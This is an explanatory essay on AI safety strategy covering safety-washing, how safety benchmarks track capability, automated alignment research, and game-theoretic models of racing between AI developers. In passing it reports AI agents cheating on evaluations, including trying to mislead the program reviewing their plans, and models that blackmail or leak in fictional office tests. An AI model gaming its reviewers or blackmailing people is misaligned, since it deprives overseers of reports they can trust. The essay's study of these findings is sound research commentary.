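Safety research can also do harm without making any model more capable. It can do this through safety-washing, which means using safety work or language to make a product or company seem safer than it is. Critics in the field say a visible safety team helps a company hire idealistic engineers, some of whom end up making its models stronger. The team also gives the company something to show legislators considering stricter rules, and makes the public more willing to let the company train ever larger models. The team can help the company's image even if it has no power and falls further behind with each new model.

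*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen without anyone lying. People assume that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety work, even when the same work would pass as an ordinary capabilities paper with different authors and framing. Researchers describe projects as safety to please funders, and companies report whichever safety scores have gone up. For example, BBQ, a test for social bias, includes ambiguous questions to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Other questions, included for comparison, contain the information needed to answer them. More capable models do better on this second group because they read better, but Google DeepMind has reported those scores as a safety measure.

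If serious researchers stop working with a company, it can still use safety language to reassure legislators and hire people who complain less. Working at the frontier also makes researchers' warnings more credible. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argues that the 2023 statement on extinction risk had the effect it did because leading AI researchers signed it. If everyone who worried about AI had left the field years before, governments asking the experts would have heard that there was no problem. The same researchers can therefore make stricter rules more or less likely, depending on whether they alarm legislators or reassure them. What a safety team publishes when it disagrees with its employer is better evidence of which it is doing than the team's size.

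Another objection doesn't assume that anyone acts in bad faith. Suppose outside researchers show that a new safeguard is needed, but no law requires it. Careful companies adopt it and slow down, while careless ones ignore it. The careless companies pull ahead, attract more investment, and use their better models to build the next ones. On this argument, when regulation is weak, strong safety research could leave a more reckless company in the lead than weak research would.

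The argument depends on safety being a burden to companies. RLHF wasn't a burden to the companies that used it, because it improved their products, and the companies with the best safety grades are also among the most capable. But a safety method that improves products brings back the problem of spillover, because careless companies will adopt it without being forced to and it will probably speed up the field. A method that only costs money won't speed anything up, but careless companies won't use it unless someone makes them. Researchers can avoid this dilemma by making safeguards very cheap or by working for rules that apply to every company.

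### How far do safety scores follow capability?

Ren and colleagues tried to measure how closely safety and capability are connected. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the scale along which the models differ most. That scale captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

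| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
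| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by training a larger model and call the result progress on safety. These tests included the test of preferred answers, which is close to what RLHF trains for.

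These figures compare finished models, so they can't show whether a safety technique made any of those models more capable, which is the spillover in question. A high correlation mostly means that the problem will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers have good reason to work on something else. A low correlation doesn't make a test good. The result for biological weapons was close to inevitable, because that test gives higher scores to models that know less, and more capable models know more.

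The models in that study are now old. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested newer models working as agents, which use tools and take several steps to finish a task. They ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When the researchers extended the office comparison to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and they couldn't rule out that the change was due to chance.

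The way a test is scored also mattered. In R-Judge, one of the four, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the agent acted safely. More capable models had higher headline scores but were hardly better at correctly clearing harmless records. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models that produced valid results. Wang and colleagues call their work exploratory, and one of their findings shows why. Across seven models, those that were better at clearing harmless records tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but this connection disappeared across 18 models.

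More capability doesn't reliably make models safer, so research aimed at safety itself can still help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, found that safety and capability gains were only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general improvement alone would predict.

### Can capable models do the safety research?

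The best recent evidence for the aeroplane view comes from an Anthropic study in which AI systems did the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the results. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

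The researchers scored each method on three to five safety tests. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these fractions in a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't win by improving on one test and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

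For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a safety test that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

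The contest favored the agents. The human researchers submitted one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the agents benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct comparison. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

In another trial, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The scores covered only the ten failures, but they suggest that some safeguards could become cheap enough that a careless company would have little excuse for leaving them out.

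This is Anthropic's account of its own models, although the researchers have published the code for others to check. The capability check caught methods that made a model worse but did not track improvements, so it can't show whether the safety work also advanced capabilities. Nothing obvious stops a company from using the same agents to raise scores on capability tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will progress more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get and the worst alignment failures may only appear over days of work.

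The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they ran the same model again hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. The researchers caught these cases and excluded them. Cheating and honest mistakes would both be much harder to spot in work without clear scores. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results neither people nor AI systems can check well. Even without deliberate sabotage by an AI system, errors in this work could add up to a convincing but false case that the next model is safe. A company persuaded by that case would go ahead more confidently, even though the model was no safer.

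### A test for joint research

A textbook page, *Safety and General Capabilities*, advises researchers to watch for capability gains from their work and to try to speed up safety by more than they speed up capability. That is sensible but hard to apply to a particular project. Four questions make it easier:

1. Would a larger model solve the problem anyway? If so, the research adds little.
2. Would a product team pay for the result? If so, someone will probably do the work without help from safety researchers, and their help mainly brings it forward.
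3. When researchers apply the method to one fixed model, how much does safety improve and how much does capability? They should report both, including capability gains.
4. Would a company that doesn't care about safety use it? If not, the project needs a way to make the safeguard cheap, or a rule that requires it.

Work on common misconceptions does badly on the first two questions, since larger models make fewer factual mistakes and customers want accurate answers. RLHF did badly on the second, so the case for it depended on the harder safety work that was supposed to follow. Reducing flattery seems to do better, because more capable models flattered more in the 2024 figures and a company may have little commercial reason to stop a model from telling customers what they want to hear. Removing knowledge useful for weapons also does well on the first three questions, but careless companies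 won't do it unless the law requires it.

The test is hardest to apply to work on supervising AI systems whose output people can't judge. Christiano considers this one of the most valuable kinds of research on human feedback, and it could help with the failures that customers never notice. But it would also let companies train models on harder tasks, and scores on the two benchmarks for it that Ren and colleagues examined tracked models' general capability almost as closely as any in their study. A joint project on this problem should begin by building a benchmark that a model can't pass just by being more capable.

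Researchers don't have to publish an idea that would mainly help capability. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* suggests keeping such an idea private if anyone building advanced AI is bound to discover it eventually, then publishing the safety work that depends on it once they do. This is harder in a joint project, because the developer already knows the idea and can use it before anyone else does.

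## Why would a developer that wants safety still cut corners?

Suppose a safeguard works but delays a new model by two months. A company whose leaders believe in the danger it guards against, and would gladly wait if everyone else did, may still skip it. OpenAI's charter raised this problem early on. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recounts that OpenAI was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

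Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could put AI companies in this position. By cooperation they meant only that each company takes enough care over safety. The companies could still compete over everything else.

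### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In the table below, companies A and B each decide whether to take care or cut corners. The payoffs are invented, higher is better, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts corners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B takes care, A gets a payoff of 3 by also taking care and 5 by cutting corners and releasing first. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by cutting corners too. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care.

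Both 5s might instead be 2s, perhaps because customers avoid a company that rushes or because its leaders dislike the risk they are running. If B takes care, A now prefers to take care too (3 against 2), but if B cuts corners, A still prefers to do the same (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Grace's game with a 50% chance of catastrophe, in which each player's best move was to copy the other, is also a stag hunt.

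In the stag hunt, A's better choice depends on how much it trusts B. Let p be the probability A assigns to B taking care. Taking care is then worth 3p to A on average, and cutting corners is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Taking care is better if p is more than one half, so a company may stop cutting corners if it becomes more confident that its rival will take care.

If p is the probability that a company's rival takes care, then in the prisoner's dilemma the company's expected payoff is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, for cutting corners and 3p for taking care. Cutting corners therefore has the higher payoff whatever p is. Trust increases the temptation, because a company gains 2 by cutting corners if it is certain its rival will take care, but only 1 if it is certain its rival will cut corners. Friendly meetings between chief executives can't fix this unless they change the payoffs.

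Repetition can change these incentives, since companies release models repeatedly. Suppose two companies each take care until the other cuts corners, then cut corners in every later round. A company that cuts corners first gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, while taking care would have kept earning it 3 per round. If there is always more than a 50% chance of another round, each company does better by taking care. But Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progress comes in a sudden leap, the race may be more like a game played once. A company that expects to leave everyone behind has little reason to fear retaliation.

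Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) treats races over capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a race between countries to build superintelligence a "trust dilemma". They argue that such a race would raise the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, so countries that want to survive should prefer mutual restraint.

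Whether a developer cuts corners may depend on how dangerous it is to do so. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race for a hidden number of rounds. A company moves forward 1 step by developing safely or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely, but unsafe steps raise its risk of a setback. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out what happens if each company always plays safe or always plays unsafe. If the maximum setback risk is below 51.5%, only unsafe play is stable. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, both companies playing safe and both playing unsafe are stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 92.1%, only safe play is stable. These percentages depend on the game's prize and speeds, so they aren't estimates for real companies.

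### What makes cooperation likelier?

Askell and colleagues list five factors, each of which corresponds to part of the calculation above:

- High trust: each company is more confident that the other will take care (a higher p).
- Shared upside: both gain more when both take care (the 3s rise).
- Low exposure: a company that takes care alone loses less (the 0s rise).
- Low advantage: a company that cuts corners alone gains less (the 5s or 2s fall).
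- Shared downside: both lose more when both cut corners (the 1s fall).

In the stag hunt, A had to be more than 50% confident that B would be careful. Raising the 3 to 4, raising the 0 to 0.5, lowering the 2 to 1, or lowering the 1 to 0.5 would each reduce that threshold to about 33%. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of these changes to the 3, 0 or 1 would give A enough reason to be careful, because cheating on a careful rival would still give A 5.

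Trust between the companies was mixed in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all voiced support in September for Amodei's call to slow the growth of capabilities. But voicing support doesn't commit them to slowing down, and after the weakened pause pledges and xAI's missing Grok 4 results, rivals have reason to wait for proof that they will. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) suggested that companies build trust by disclosing how much they spend on safety and working together on safety benchmarks.

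AI companies could all benefit from public confidence in their industry. OpenAI noted that airlines benefit commercially because governments are vigilant about safety and investigate every incident. For now, the gain for AI companies is probably smaller, because customers can't see many of the failures that matter most, so a careful industry wouldn't get full credit for avoiding them.

Exposure looks like a more serious problem. Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models are nearly level, so if only one company waited two months, it could lose customers to a very similar product. OpenAI contrasted this with the European Union's rules on lead in electronics. Manufacturers that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from one that didn't, because it couldn't sell its products there. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, offers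 no such protection. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

The advantage from cutting corners is also hard to remove. A manufacturer gains nothing by making a non-standard USB connector, because it won't fit anyone's devices, but a developer that skips safety tests can still sell a model that works well in customers' software. Safeguards that take little time or money would help, and Anthropic's automated researchers may provide some. But if AI systems begin to build their own successors, a small lead could grow into a large one, and cutting corners would become more tempting.

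OpenAI's example of shared downside was the Three Mile Island accident, after which the American nuclear industry funded a private regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider the institute more successful than the chemical industry's equivalent, possibly because a government regulator can back it up with sanctions. AI companies had a similar warning in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The calls to slow down came two months later, though the timing alone doesn't show that the attack caused them. Such a warning makes companies cooperate only if they expect the next accident to hurt all of them, wherever it happens.

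### Racing to the precipice

The payoff table treats care as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead models competing teams that choose how much care to take.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works is the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

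A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, or how much worse a team thinks a rival's safe win is than its own. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Every team in the model wants safety in the sense that it would choose complete safety if it had no rivals, because precautions would then have no downside.

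Suppose now that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses s, the second team reasons as follows:

1. To win, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ. Since a safe win is worth 1, this is also its expected payoff.
3. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team.
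4. It should therefore undercut the leader if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. In symbols, s = min(1, Δ/e). For a lead of 0.2, this gives:

| Enmity (e) | Value of a rival's safe win (1 − e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
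| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |

For example, if e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win by choosing a level just below 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while holding back is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the leader loses.

The lead and everyone's dislike of disaster are the same in all three rows, so the risk falls from 80% to zero only because the teams mind less about losing to each other. A larger lead also lowers the risk. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces the risk from 80% to 60%.

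Shared goals help by lowering enmity (e), but a shared wish to avoid disaster isn't enough, since every team in the model already has that. The teams also need to believe that a rival would use a safe AI well. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis, and possibly Musk, would create an "AGI dictatorship". Someone who believes that about a rival has an enmity close to 1, however much both of them worry about alignment. But in its 2018 charter, quoted by Askell and colleagues, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead, which in the model means treating e as zero for that project.

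The friendships and shared funders that link AI companies might also lower enmity, at least among their staff. This is one benefit of the alliance between developers and safety researchers that doesn't depend on any particular piece of research.

### More rivals and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when there are more teams, or when the teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

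| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. Knowing more about where the teams stand also raises it, which surprised the researchers. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a small cut in safety will win the race or just make its own AI more dangerous. If everyone can see that two teams are close, the leader knows the second team could overtake it with a small cut in safety, so it has to cut first.

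There are exceptions. If µ and e are both 0.2, the chance of disaster is 67% when two teams know everything and 89% when each knows only its own capability. More teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win against more teams.

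### How realistic is the race?

The model is too pessimistic about safety if applied literally to 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that Δ is nearly zero, and the model then predicts that the leader will take almost no precautions unless enmity is also nearly zero. But both companies spend money and time on safety, even if their critics want much more. At least three of the model's assumptions may explain the difference.

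This account of the race assumes a single winner. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies might instead be in a race that never ends, and that a company can benefit from entering a market late because it can learn from the leader's research. They still expect companies to rush if the gaps between them are small and being ahead brings some advantage.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a model to estimate how much the prize matters. Three companies decide how much computing power to devote to capabilities research during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a company's chance of the prize but doesn't guarantee it, and a catastrophe wipes out all three. When the companies race in the model, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe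 is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%. If they race but the market rewards speed only half as strongly, the period lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%.

In this model, a racing company accepts another month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule would require. One reason is that each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. The larger reason is that delay gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize. More rivals make this worse, as in the 2013 model. Two companies take 28 months with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five take 15 months with an 81% chance.

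These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities research. When he started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowered it to about 4%, so the gap between racing and cooperating shrank from 69 percentage points to 21.

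Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety work only slows a developer down. That isn't always true, since training on human feedback improved the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which spending on safety lowers costs for the firms that build products on an AI model. But it assumes that the model's developer faces no liability or loss of reputation for accidents, so the developer would benefit only through the fee it negotiates with those firms. Askell and colleagues also point out that the basic argument holds even if safety work speeds a developer up, provided that spending the same money elsewhere would speed it up more.

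The third assumption is that there is no regulator. Drug companies also want to be first to market, but regulation, lawsuits and customers stop them from neglecting safety. These pressures are weaker for AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of how well these work in the long term is limited.

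Rules also have to cover how fast companies develop. The White House accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan tested a stronger version of this idea by making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The companies responded by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe only fell from 75% to 54%. When a common rule on speed was added to the same safety spending, the chance was 4%.

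One company can't do much alone in Gan's model. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they spend on capabilities research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter as far as it would fall under the common rule. But the model leaves out the possibility that a careful company's success leads customers or regulators to demand the same care from its rivals.

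### Can the danger itself stop the race?

One might expect companies to stop racing once the danger is large enough. Recent models disagree about whether they would.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, changed an important feature of the 2013 model. In that model, losing to a bitter enemy could be as bad as a disaster. They let a disaster be worse than any defeat, and they had countries choose between pausing and racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. Four outcomes are possible, depending on the cost of a catastrophe and the gap between the countries:

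- Both pause because racing isn't worth the risk.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each will do so only if it trusts the other, as in a stag hunt.
- The country in front pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

The last outcome weakens the hope that a careful leader can make the race safe. The main conclusion is more hopeful, since a high enough cost makes pausing in each country's own interest, but both countries have to believe in that cost. The paper is also a preprint, and it is about governments, not developers. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

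Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND reached a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they found that the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, with mutual restraint as a stable outcome, when the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

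Tan himself argues that once a race has begun, greater danger doesn't slow it. As a simplified example, suppose a rival is about to deploy a system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company could deploy an equally dangerous system first. If it does, it has an 80% chance of the prize and a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it waits, it gets no prize and still faces a 20% chance of catastrophe. Because the risk is the same either way, the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision.

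Much of the disagreement is about how a rival responds when one side holds back. Tan is right if the rival will deploy regardless, because restraint then achieves nothing. But if restraint might lead the rival to hold back too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way. People who think the AI race can still be stopped will find his starting point too pessimistic.

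Tan's remedies are meant to make the choice matter to each company again. Governments could make a company pay for the harm its unsafe AI causes, so that deploying first costs it more than waiting, or companies could agree to share the prize. Tan admits that nobody can collect damages after human extinction, but he thinks the threat of damages could still deter a company because it can't know beforehand how bad a failure will be.

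Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, studied companies that can respond to each other at any time. Two companies choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate, g. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading company gets ahead of safety research. Each company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the disaster risk is a constant λ whenever a company is ahead of safety research, then:

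- both companies can keep to the pace of safety research if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β);
- both companies can end up racing if λ is no more than (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies can't sustain a slow pace, even though racing may destroy them both. Above 1, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival races. Between the limits, the companies can either race or slow down, and both would be better off if both slowed down. In one example in this range, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned 0.3396, against 0.3448 for racing. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it keeps the leader racing unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

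So danger can stop the race in this model, and in the middle range the outcome depends on trust. Lower rivalry doesn't help here, unlike in the 2013 result. If β falls, the companies gain more from racing together, so the danger has to be higher before they can agree to slow down. The companies in this model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

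### What should rivals tell each other?

Sharing information is one of the most common proposals for cooperation between AI companies, but the models have conflicting results on whether it makes development safer. In the 2013 model, companies usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a safe pace.

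The models differ in what companies can do with information about their rivals. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use what it knows about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that sees its rival speed up can speed up in response, and fear of that response keeps both slow. If companies hide new models until release, a company that speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, a long enough delay in noticing makes a slow pace impossible to sustain.

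Companies need information about each other's capabilities to enforce an agreement to slow down, but that information is risky when they have no such agreement. Rivals without an agreement can still share safety methods, accident reports and evidence about which safeguards work. They should be more careful with details of how strong their next models are and when they will finish training them. Safety information can't be fully separated from capability information, because safety test results often reveal something about what a model can do.

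Gan considers the most extreme form of sharing, in which every company immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead, so none would have a reason to race, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. He doesn't expect this in practice. Companies would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. His model also counts only the danger from misaligned AI, so it leaves out the harm people could do with the findings.

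Fudenberg and Koh suggest that if companies agree to slow down, an outside organisation such as METR could embed an evaluator in each one to track its progress, so that rivals would learn of a breach before the new model was released. The evaluator might only need to report whether each company was keeping to the agreed pace, which would reveal much less to its rivals about how to overtake it than a full account of its models would.

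## Can one careful company raise the standards of its rivals?

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves little, because its rivals hardly respond. Anthropic's strategy depends on a much stronger response. Its chief executive hopes for a race to the top, in which one developer's good safety practice pushes the others to match it. Amodei (2026) described this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as making safety "something on which AI companies compete".

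Amodei explains the race to the top more fully in his November essay. He writes that a company shows a responsible practice is workable, and something like market pressure then leads other companies to copy it. He says the phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

### How would good practice spread?

Amodei expects companies to adopt each other's safety methods once someone has published them. RLHF spread widely, but it made products better, so any company had a reason to use it. Companies have less reason to copy a safeguard that annoys customers. Anthropic, for example, blocks help with chemical and biological weapons using classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and these sometimes block harmless requests too. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling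 Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the company wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse for such weapons without something like that policy. Anthropic (2026) says that some other companies now run similar classifiers, but it doesn't name them or show that they got the idea from Anthropic.

Amodei tells the recruitment story in most detail. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that whenever one accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check this. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety work, so rivals may misjudge how much recruits care about it. A rival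 could also limit its response to things recruits can see, such as a new document or a bigger safety team. The pressure only reaches companies that compete for the same people.

Amodei claims only that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. Customers miss many of the most important failures, and journalists can write about those failures only if somebody discloses them.

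Amodei thinks companies improve public oversight when they publish detailed accounts of the risks their models pose. Karnofsky adds that if several companies publish risk reports, outsiders can compare them, and a thin one will look bad. He says how much that matters depends on how worried people are about AI. Mowshowitz has learned a lot from the reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google, which often contain things that embarrass the company. But he doesn't see how anyone could write requirements for these reports that xAI or Meta couldn't game if they wanted to. It would also be hard to prove that a rival had copied Anthropic's reports. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that a Californian law and a European code of practice ask companies for broadly similar information.

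### Does the careful company have to lead?

Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, because it has more power to raise its rivals' standards. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. In a footnote, he adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still start a race to the top, though a weaker one.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races and drawing its rivals into both, one towards better safety practice and one towards superintelligence. If Anthropic can also get its rivals to improve their safety practice from second place, he sees even less reason for it to pursue the lead.

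The earlier illustration, in which a year of research lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, can show what they disagree about. Suppose a leading company's example lowers the risk by 4 points, but its lead brings dangerous AI forward by a year. The net reduction is 2 points. If the company stayed just behind the leader, its example might lower the risk by 3 points, and it might bring dangerous AI forward by only three months, for a net reduction of 2.5 points. Staying behind would be better. But if its example lowered the risk by only 2 points from there, the net reduction would be 1.5 points and leading would be better. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

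Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it does so only sometimes. But leading has become more dangerous by Amodei's own account. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

### The spread of safety frameworks

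Frontier safety frameworks are the best-documented test of this. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy required Anthropic to have stronger protection against misuse and theft if a model could, for instance, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic hoped that other companies would write similar policies and that these would eventually shape the law.

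OpenAI was next, announcing in October 2023 that it was working on a "Preparedness Framework" and publishing a first version that December. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if every risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing a model if it couldn't get every risk below critical.

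Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024 with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Magic, a smaller AI developer, published a policy that July. A year after Anthropic published its policy, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only these four companies. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve, adding Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

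Anthropic counts this as a success and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

### Imitation or government pressure?

METR was also a source of the idea. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch it, before he joined Anthropic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with newer laws, credits METR with introducing the proposal and doesn't mention Anthropic. So some of the companies that seem to have copied Anthropic may have been responding to METR.

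In September 2023, the month Anthropic published its policy, Britain's Technology Secretary also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK Government, 2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, starting with "responsible capability scaling".

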